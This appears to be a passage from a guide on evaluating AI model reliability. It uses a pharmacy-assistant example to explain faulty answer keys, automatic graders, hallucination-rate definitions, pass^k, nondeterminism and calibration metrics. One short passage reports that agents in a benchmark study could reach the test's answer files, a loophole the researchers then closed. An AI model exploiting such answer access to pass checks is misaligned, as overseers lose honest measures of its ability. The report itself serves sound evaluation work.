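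Simple questions also have wrong answer keys. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up samples from 15 older benchmarks that many people regarded as solved. They gave each question to several models and checked by hand every question that at least one model answered differently from the key. They corrected wrong keys and deleted ambiguous or contradictory questions. One question stated that there were 14 bags of cookies and then asked how many bags there were, and the answer key had 2.

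On 8 of the 14 benchmarks where the researchers could compare results before and after cleaning, most of the models' apparent errors came from flaws in the benchmark. On SVAMP, a set of school maths problems, the average model got 18.8 of 300 questions wrong, or 6.3%. On the 273 questions left after cleaning, it got 4.3 wrong, or 1.6%. On GSM8K, a similar test, the average fell only from 3.4% to 1.9%, so about half the errors were real rather than noise. The models date from January 2025 or earlier. Newer ones presumably make fewer real errors, so faulty keys would account for an even larger share of their apparent errors. The method also misses any bad question on which all the models agreed with the key.

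New tests need the same care. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which uses emotional simulated customers, reports that a manual review of all 580 tasks before release found 101 that needed correction.

The pharmacy chain has no published key, but the pharmacists who grade the answers can make mistakes too. A colleague should therefore recheck both the 20 answers marked wrong and a random sample of those marked right, without knowing how the first grader marked them. Rechecking only the 20 could make the estimate too low. If the colleague overturned three of them, the error rate would fall to 3.4%. But if the first graders had also missed errors in 1% of the other 480 answers, about five more answers would be wrong, and the true rate would be about 4.4%.

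### Automatic graders

Pharmacists can grade 500 answers by hand, but probably not 500 from each of three models every time someone edits the assistant's instructions. So evaluators often use a program or another language model to grade the answers. These graders have faults too. For example, Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in HCAST, another agent test, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

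Suppose the chain's automatic grader flags 90% of wrong answers but also 5% of right ones. If the true error rate is 4%, then out of 500 answers the grader flags 18 of the 20 wrong ones and 24 of the 480 right ones. Those 42 flags give an apparent error rate of 8.4%. The grader classifies most answers correctly, but its estimate is more than double the true rate because there are so many more right answers to flag by mistake.

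If the chain knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the total. Call the true error rate p, the apparent rate a, the share of wrong answers flagged s, and the share of right answers flagged f. Then

a = p × s + (1 − p) × f

and solving for p gives

p = (a − f) / (s − f) = (0.084 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.04

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. With it, the chain can estimate the overall error rate but can't tell which 24 of the 42 flagged answers were fine.

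The correction is unreliable when errors are rare. The chain has to estimate f by running the grader on answers that pharmacists have already marked right. If the grader flagged 10 of 200 such answers, the estimate would be 5%, with a Wilson interval from 2.7% to 9.0%. The corrected error rate would be 6.5% if f were 2.7%, but negative, which is impossible, if f were 9.0%. An audit of 200 right answers is therefore too small to be of much use. Even if the chain knew s and f exactly, dividing by 0.85 would magnify the sampling error and widen the simple interval from 2.3–5.7% to about 1.1–6.9%.

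The formula also gives wrong results if s and f were different in the audit. A grader might spot wrong opening hours easily but miss wrong doses, so an audit made up mostly of routine questions would overstate how well it catches errors about medicines. A grader built on the same model as the assistant may also make the same mistakes and so fail to flag them. A partial remedy is to divide the grading among models from different companies. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis does this in some of its tests, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). If a grader flags right and wrong answers equally often, s − f is zero and no correction is possible.

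Evaluators often report how frequently a grader agrees with people, but this is a poor measure when errors are rare. In *DocOps* (2026), a test of agents that edit documents, the automatic grader agreed with a manual check on 122 of 128 decisions, or 95%. That rate may well be fine for that test. But if an assistant is wrong 4% of the time, a grader that marks every answer right will agree with the pharmacists 96% of the time and find no errors.

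DocOps also reports a more informative test, in which the grader caught 174 of 180 faults planted in documents. The pharmacy chain could likewise estimate s by changing doses in correct answers, although planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

It seems better to have pharmacists grade all 500 answers when deciding whether to deploy the assistant. An automatic grader is more useful for detecting changes between versions, because a bias that stays the same across versions distorts the comparison less.

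### What a hallucination rate divides by

When a model states something false as if it were fact, people often call it a hallucination. Published hallucination rates can differ several-fold for the same answers, because evaluators divide the number of wrong answers by different things. The table shows two invented models that each face 100 questions and may decline to answer:

| Wrong answers divided by | 50 right, 5 wrong, 45 declined | 90 right, 5 wrong, 5 declined |
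|---|---|---|
| All questions | 5% | 5% |
| Questions attempted | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 10% | 50% |

A deployer can use the first version to estimate the total number of wrong answers. The second is the chance that an answer the model gives is wrong. The third measures how often a model answers anyway when it doesn't have the right answer. The second model looks much worse on this third version, although it gives the same number of wrong answers and 40 more right ones. The pharmacy's assistant had to answer every question in its first test, so it would score 100% on the third version even if it had got only one question wrong.

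Artificial Analysis uses the third version in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The original test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and repaired some that were ambiguous or had errors, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. It puts each question to a model once, and a grading model, GPT-5.6 Luna, marks the response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

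incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The test also has a net score, which rewards correct answers, penalizes incorrect ones and ignores refusals. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads the latest results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. This is a big improvement on November 2025, when the best models scored only slightly above 0 on the original test (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The gap between 79 and 67 implies that Fable gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. It did not answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate, which is the share of those questions where it gave a wrong answer, is roughly 12/21, or 57%.

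Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A model can have a low rate without knowing much if it declines most of the questions it can't answer.

Hallucination rates are easy to misread. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), an article on a technology news site, reports that the model hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions, but that percentage is a share of only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The article also puts Carbon among the models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, the model gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of 55%).

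Artificial Analysis gave the models hard questions and no documents to consult, so these rates wouldn't apply to a pharmacy assistant that mostly answers easy questions and can read the leaflets. When the chain runs its own test, it should report how many questions the assistant answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer, so that anyone can calculate the rate they need.

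## How to test whether a model gives the same right answer every time

In the pharmacy chain's first test, the assistant got 20 of 500 questions wrong, an error rate of 4%. The chain asked each question only once, so it can't tell whether the assistant always gets those 20 wrong, or whether tomorrow it would get them right and 20 others wrong.

Two measures describe repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal ordinary accuracy. The table shows two extreme cases for an assistant with 96% accuracy:

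| | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 4% of questions always fail | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Every question fails independently 4% of the time | 96% | over 99.99% | 85% |

The 85% is 0.96 to the fourth power. At a million questions a year, customers get about 40,000 wrong answers in both cases, but the chain can deal with them differently in each.

Fixed failures are usually easier to guard against, as long as the failing questions have something recognisable in common, because the chain can rewrite the instructions or send those topics to a pharmacist. If failures are independent, the chain could ask the model each question three times and use the majority answer, which would cut the error rate from 4% to at most 0.5%. This would roughly triple the running cost, and it would not correct fixed failures.

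pass@k suits jobs where something can pick out the good attempt, such as a program that runs tests on code. A parent who receives one answer about a child's dose can't do this, so pass^k matters more to the chain.

### Estimating pass^k

To estimate both measures for one question, an evaluator runs the model n times and counts the correct answers, c. Kelly and colleagues use these standard formulas:

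pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a model gets a question right in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and only 5 of them leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Simply raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, and this shortcut is too high on average. The evaluator then averages the results over all the questions.

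The chain can learn a lot by asking only the 20 failed questions again. If the same questions always fail, all 20 answers will be wrong again. If every question independently has a 4% chance of failing each time, only about one will be. Suppose 12 are wrong. Then a question that fails once has about a 60% chance of failing again, so two customers who ask the same question will both get a wrong answer 2.4% of the time (60% of 4%). They will get one right answer and one wrong answer 3.2% of the time. These estimates are rough because they rely on only 20 questions. Even if the 4% is exact, the 3.2% could plausibly be anything from 1.8% to 4.9%.

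### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

At temperature zero the decoder makes no random draw among tokens, yet the answers can still differ between runs.

Part of the reason is rounding. Computers usually store these numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can change the result. A forum summary, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. But rounding isn't the full explanation. In the original post of the same name, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, shows that a graphics chip can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result.

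The rest of the explanation is batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. When the batch size changes, the software may add numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the scores of the candidate tokens. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that this varying load is the main reason nearly all language model services give varying results. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem because, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, a seed controls only the sampling.

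Such tiny changes matter only when the top two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same text both alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%, and in all 62 the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. When they ran the text alone twice, nothing changed.

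Even a rate of 0.19% matters, because one changed token can alter everything after it. If each token had that chance of changing, a 300-token answer would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one change. In a test that used a less precise number format, 53.8% of the answers to school maths problems differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Training the model to separate its top two scores more widely reduced this to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

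It's also easy to miss the problem by testing only one text length. The researchers found no effect with texts of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried, but with 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the positions.

A change in a model's wording is harmless if the meaning stays the same, but sometimes the final answer changes too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy on AIME'24, a maths competition, varied by up to 9%, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

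Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that doing so slowed SGLang, a program for running language models, by about 34% on average. A deployer that rents a model usually can't make this change itself. Even if the developer made it, it would guarantee the same answer only for requests with exactly the same text, and two parents will rarely type the same question in the same words.

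### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Humanity's First Exam, the Google DeepMind benchmark of easy tasks, tests whether a model answers correctly both when a question is repeated and when it is changed. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that need the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The correct answer can differ between variants.

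Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt to 18 models six times. Their main measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four prompts right on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. They calculate it by multiplying the four prompts' pass^4 values:

family pass^4 = Π_j C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4)

where c_j is the number of correct answers to prompt j. The table shows the top five models, with two others for comparison:

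| Model | Single attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

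GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are only half a point apart on single attempts, but more of Sol's failures occur on some runs and not others. Astra's three prompt-level scores are almost identical, so nearly all its failures must recur on every run. The margins of error on family pass^4 are about 4 to 6 points for the top five models, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain.

Family pass^4 is a very strict measure, so a score of 80.5% does not mean that 19.5% of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer out of 24 lowers a model's score for a family from 100% to 33%. The first column is more relevant to someone asking a single question, while the last is more relevant to an organisation that will put many versions of the same task through a model and needs all of them done correctly.

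Kelly and colleagues conclude that when the best models fail these tasks, lack of ability is rarely the reason, since the models solve nearly every family at least once. This seems too generous. A family counts as solved if a model gives one right answer in 16 attempts at four different prompts, so the model could be unable to solve three of the prompts. The researchers attribute about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 to prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half to prompts it sometimes got right.

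A failure on one prompt was also only a weak sign that the model would fail on others in the same family. The top 12 models each failed on just one prompt in 61% to 85% of the families where they had any failure, and got the other three right every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. An evaluator who tests one version of a question could therefore easily miss a consistent failure on another.

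Increasing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high raised its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Most wrong answers came from misread images, so a text-only assistant should do better than the overall scores. On families without images, the top nine models scored 83% to 97%.

These figures don't predict how a model will do on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it in four attempts, and chose the variants similarly. Most of the 18 models came out later, so the researchers didn't choose the prompts to defeat them, but newer models may well share weaknesses with older ones. The researchers didn't ask people the same question repeatedly, so the results can't show whether people are more consistent.

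### Measuring consistency in agents

An agent can vary in more ways than a chatbot, because it also chooses which actions to take. Rabanser and colleagues, whose study appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
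| Robustness | Accuracy kept after tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how serious the violations are |

The formula for outcome consistency is

C_out = (1/T) Σ_t (2p̂_t − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂_t is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure, so the score means little without the accuracy beside it. A small number of runs also flatters the agent. If every task were a coin toss, the expected score from five runs would be 0.2, although the true value is 0.

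The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known faults. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also had GPT-4o reword the instructions in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In separate runs, they made tool calls fail 20% of the time, with timeouts and server errors, and changed the format of dates and field names.

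Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Agents usually chose similar actions from run to run but took them in a different order.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a live page of the study's results, gives outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. Even a score of 0.87 means that roughly 14% to 20% of tasks had mixed results over the five runs. The scores are higher than in the first draft, where a mistake in the formula gave 0 to any task with mixed results. The team also found that agents had been able to access GAIA's answers, in one case because a file with the answer was in a folder they could open. The team closed these loopholes for the final version.

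The slow rise in overall reliability is weaker evidence than it seems, because the overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and some parts of it had almost no room to improve. For example, 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for coping with tool failures. The score's rate of improvement therefore can't be compared directly with that of accuracy. The separate metrics are more informative, and they still show a problem with consistency.

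In late November 2026, the tracker covered the same 15 models as the paper. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all released in April or May, so the tracker had no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Sensitivity to rewording

Agents handled broken tools better than reworded instructions, which left them with 76% to 96% of their accuracy on the tracker. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording caused larger drops on GAIA than on τ-bench for several models. They suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent with access to the whole web can misread a question slightly and start a completely different search.

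Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, found nearly the opposite. Their agents coped with paraphrases but often failed when the task's environment changed. The two studies probably disagree because Rabanser and colleagues altered formats and names, while Raj and colleagues made some deeper changes, such as moving the description of a software bug into an unfamiliar tool that the agent had to query. A claim that an agent is robust to changes in its environment therefore means little unless the evaluator states which changes were tested.

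Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording as accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This ratio can hide changes that cancel out. If rewording makes a model fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the score is still 1. A deployer can detect these changes by comparing results task by task.

The pharmacy chain could take 50 questions about medicines, write each in four ways that customers might use, and ask every version five times, giving 1,000 answers. Answers are consistent if they give the same advice, even in different words. The charity Full Fact used this standard in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, for which it asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff checked the answers to 22 questions by hand and found a handful of clear consistency failures, including one model that abandoned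 a coherent answer.

A program could group the chain's 1,000 answers by question and dose, so pharmacists could quickly see which questions got conflicting advice. The pharmacists would still have to check the answers in each group for missing warnings. The sample is also small, because repeated answers to one question aren't independent. Even if all 20 answers to each of the 50 questions were right, the lower bound of the Wilson interval for the share of questions that pass would be about 93%.

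### Does high enough accuracy make this unnecessary?

One objection to this extra testing is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and they expect models to stay well short of that, partly because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. The benchmark argument is not very convincing for a deployer. The pharmacy's customers won't ask harder questions just because models have improved, so accuracy on their questions could get very high even while new benchmarks remain difficult.

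In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons why they could be wrong. First, their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. Second, high accuracy might make unpredictable failures tolerable. They think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for agents working alone in high-stakes settings, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. Third, reliability may be improving fast in absolute terms even if accuracy is improving faster. A straight line through their results would reach 100% reliability in three years, but they don't expect progress to be linear because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

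Newer results give the objection some support, at least on short tasks. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, accuracy on single attempts at Humanity's First Exam rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, and family pass^4, which measures repeated success, rose from 49.7% to 73.7%. But this doesn't refute the finding by Rabanser and colleagues, because pass^k rises almost automatically with accuracy, and they designed their metrics to avoid that effect.

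At 99.9% accuracy, the pharmacy chain's assistant would still give about 1,000 wrong answers a year. The chain could reasonably stop worrying about consistency at that point for routine questions, but not for children's doses. A test of 500 questions is far too small to show that the assistant has reached 99.999%.

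## How to measure calibration

The repeated tests show how much the pharmacy assistant's answers vary, but not which particular answers are likely to be wrong. To identify those, the chain needs a confidence score for each answer. Suppose the assistant attached one to each of the 500 answers in its first test. A deployer can get these scores in several ways, including asking the model, and the checks below work with any of these methods.

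The first check is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

The left side is the share of answers with confidence p that are right. If the assistant gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.9, about 90 of them should be right. The definition applies to groups of answers, so one wrong answer doesn't show that a confidence of 0.9 was too high.

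Confidence can take any value, and a test may contain only one answer at exactly 0.913. Evaluators therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The pharmacy's assistant used only three values, so each can have its own bin:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 297 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 150 | 141 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
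| 0.90 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. The model is overconfident where points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it. Here the first point is on the diagonal and the other two are below it. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so the 50 answers at 0.90 look as important as the 300 at 0.99.

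### Three scores

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |acc_b − conf_b|

For the pharmacy, the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.06, or 0.015. Lower is better, since ECE is small when the model's average confidence in each bin is close to its accuracy there. For uses where the worst case matters most, Guo and colleagues also describe a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.06 here.

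AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (n_right × n_wrong)

The test has 480 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 6,177 pairs, and the two tie in 2,496. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 7,425/9,600, or 0.77. Random numbers would score about 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would still be 0.77 if the three confidences had been 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, although ECE would have been very poor, at 0.41. It's worth checking how a published AUROC treats ties, because the formula that Rabanser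 and colleagues print counts them as zero, which would lower the pharmacy's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.64.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

At a confidence of 0.99, a right answer adds 0.0001 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.98. The pharmacy's score is 0.037, and lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

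*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains that every proper score splits into a calibration error and a remainder. For the Brier score, the calibration error is the average squared gap, here 0.0006. The remainder is the average of acc × (1 − acc) over the answers, here 0.0363. It shrinks when confidence sorts the answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

### Perfect calibration without any warning

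Now suppose that another model gives the same 500 answers but attaches a confidence of 0.96 to every one. Since 96% of them are right, its calibration is perfect:

| | Three confidence levels | Always 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.015 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.037 | 0.038 |

The second model has the lower ECE, but its confidence is useless for finding errors. If a pharmacist checked the 50 answers with the lowest confidence from the first model, they would find 8 of the 20 wrong ones. With the second model, they could only pick 50 answers at random, and would find about 2. The Brier score is better for the first model, but by so little that a reader could easily miss it, because when only 4% of answers are wrong, the score depends mostly on the error rate.

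A low ECE is also easy to get when accuracy is high. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a model with uniformly high confidence can have a deceptively low ECE. In the pharmacy's test, a model that claimed complete certainty in every answer would have an ECE of 0.04, so an ECE of 0.015 is less impressive than it looks.

Real models can come close to this extreme. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) asked 11 small models to state their confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B got 89% of a set of school science questions right with an ECE of 0.07, but its AUROC was 0.51, barely better than chance.

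Calibration and discrimination don't necessarily improve together in larger models either. The newer agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were better calibrated, but their discrimination generally improved only on τ-bench. On GAIA, some of the most recent models had worse discrimination than older ones. Better calibration therefore doesn't show that a model gives better warnings, so the chain should also ask the developer for AUROC.

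### Bins and small samples

The choice of bins can change ECE a lot, partly because opposite errors within one bin cancel out, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. Suppose a model gives 250 answers with a confidence of 0.98, of which 94% are right, and another 250 with a confidence of 0.94, of which 98% are right. With a separate bin for each confidence value, ECE is 0.04. But many evaluators use ten bins of equal width, which puts both groups in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.96. ECE is then 0, even though the model is wrong more often when it is more confident, a problem that its AUROC of 0.37 does reveal.

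Calibration estimates for language models are especially sensitive to the choice of bins, because the models use few distinct confidence values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. When answers are this concentrated, most equal-width bins are nearly empty, and a small change in the boundaries can move hundreds of answers from one bin to another.

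On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, even though the answers and confidences were identical. When Dai and Wang asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 20 instead, the two methods differed by only 0.006. Comparing ECE between models requires using the same bins for both. One way to choose the number of bins is to keep adding them as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, as *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) does.

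Adding bins can make ECE less accurate, because each bin then contains fewer answers and its measured accuracy is less certain. ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive, so random gaps add up instead of cancelling. Berta and colleagues therefore describe binned ECE as biased upwards. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), which studies a version with squared gaps, the bias becomes negligible only when the number of bins is small relative to the sample.

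The bias matters for the pharmacy even with three bins. If the assistant's confidences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 were exactly right, tests of this size would still give an ECE of about 0.009 on average, and about 13% of them would give 0.015 or more. The measured ECE of 0.015 is therefore only weak evidence that the assistant is overconfident.

Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error without bins. They fit a correction to the confidences on part of the data, then measure how much calibration error it removes on the rest. Since an imperfect correction misses some of the error, this estimate is too low on average. An evaluator could report it beside the binned ECE to show how much the result depends on the method.

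Neither method protects against a wrong answer key. An agent that confidently solves a task but is marked wrong looks overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, measured calibration improved more noticeably than most of their other reliability scores.

### Calibration within groups and after a shift

Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration for some users or topics. For example, 50 of the 500 questions might be about medicines, and the model that always gives 0.96 might get 5 of them wrong. It would then be overconfident by 6 percentage points on medicines and slightly underconfident on the other questions, but its overall ECE would still be 0.

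The chain can find this by measuring calibration separately for each group. As with error rates, it needs enough questions from each group to get more than a rough answer.

Results can also be divided by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from eight families on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. LLaMA3's ECE was 4.6% in English but averaged 23.1% in the other languages, where the model was underconfident. Aya, which its developer trained for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Qwen3's gap between English and the other languages was only 1.6 points, so a large gap isn't inevitable. These are fairly small models, and larger ones may do better, but a chain with customers who write in Polish or Bengali can't assume that results in English apply to them.

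Calibration can also get worse after testing. If medicine questions rose from 10% to 20% of the total during a flu season, the constant model's accuracy would fall from 96% to about 95.3%, and its confidence of 0.96 would be too high. A model calibrated within each topic would not have this problem, because its average confidence would fall along with its accuracy. Changes within a topic, such as questions about a new medicine or customers giving much less detail, could still make both models miscalibrated.

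*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Ovadia and colleagues that calibration gets worse under distribution shift even when accuracy partly holds up. A stable error rate after launch therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence estimates are still reliable. Training can improve calibration somewhat. In *CALIBER* (2026), models trained to estimate their confidence on maths problems also had lower ECE on science and trivia questions than with the best rival method, but their reliability diagrams still departed from the diagonal.

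### When two answers mean the same

In a multiple-choice test, a model's confidence can be the probability it assigns to the letter it chose, and that letter is either right or wrong. Confidence and correctness are both harder to measure with free text. "Wait six hours" and "leave a gap of 6 hours" are the same advice, but the model assigns a separate probability to each wording. The probability of any exact sentence can therefore be tiny even if the model would almost always give that advice.

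To get the probability of the advice, an evaluator has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that mean the same thing, which requires a rule for deciding when they do. Suppose the chain asks one question ten times. Nine answers recommend a six-hour gap, each in different words, and the tenth recommends four hours. The confidence in six hours is 0.9 if answers with the same advice count as the same, but each answer has a confidence of only 0.1 if the texts must be identical.

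The rule can also be too loose. If it ignores warnings, it will group an answer that tells people with stomach ulcers to avoid ibuprofen with one that doesn't, and the confidence will be too high for both. The chain should probably treat two answers as the same only if they give the same dose, timing and warnings.

Deciding which free-text answers are right causes similar trouble. The multilingual study by Zhou and colleagues used mainly multiple-choice questions because automatic measures of correctness for free text often disagree, and switching measures can reverse a conclusion. A reliability diagram for the pharmacy would therefore need to use the written definition of an error from the first test every time.

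### Repairing calibration after training

If confidence is consistently too high or too low, an evaluator can adjust it without retraining the model. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling are two standard methods. For a single confidence c, they give

Temperature scaling: q = σ(logit(c) / T)

Platt scaling: q = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

where q is the new confidence, logit(c) is log(c / (1 − c)), and σ converts the result back into a number between 0 and 1. A temperature T above 1 pulls confidence towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes it towards 0 or 1. The evaluator fits T, or a and b, on answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Unlike the decoder's temperature, this T has no effect on which answer the model gives.

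Platt published his method in 1999, and Guo and colleagues popularized the simpler one, temperature scaling, in 2017. They found that the neural networks of the time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much more overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, reduced it to 1.3% and took a fraction of a second to run.

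The pharmacy has less to gain from recalibration. The best-fitting temperature is about 1.15, which changes the three confidences to 0.98, 0.95 and 0.87 and lowers ECE from 0.015 to 0.012. Platt scaling gives 0.99, 0.95 and 0.82, with an ECE of 0.008. These small gains overstate the improvement because they were measured on the same answers used to fit the adjustments. Chance alone could also produce the original ECE of 0.015.

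Neither adjustment changes AUROC, which stays at 0.77. Shen proves that any strictly increasing adjustment keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Platt scaling meets this condition whenever a is positive. (When a model chooses among several options and the evaluator divides all their scores by T, as Guo and colleagues did, the top option stays the same, but the order of confidence between questions can change a little.) *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) also reports that temperature scaling cannot create discrimination where there was none.

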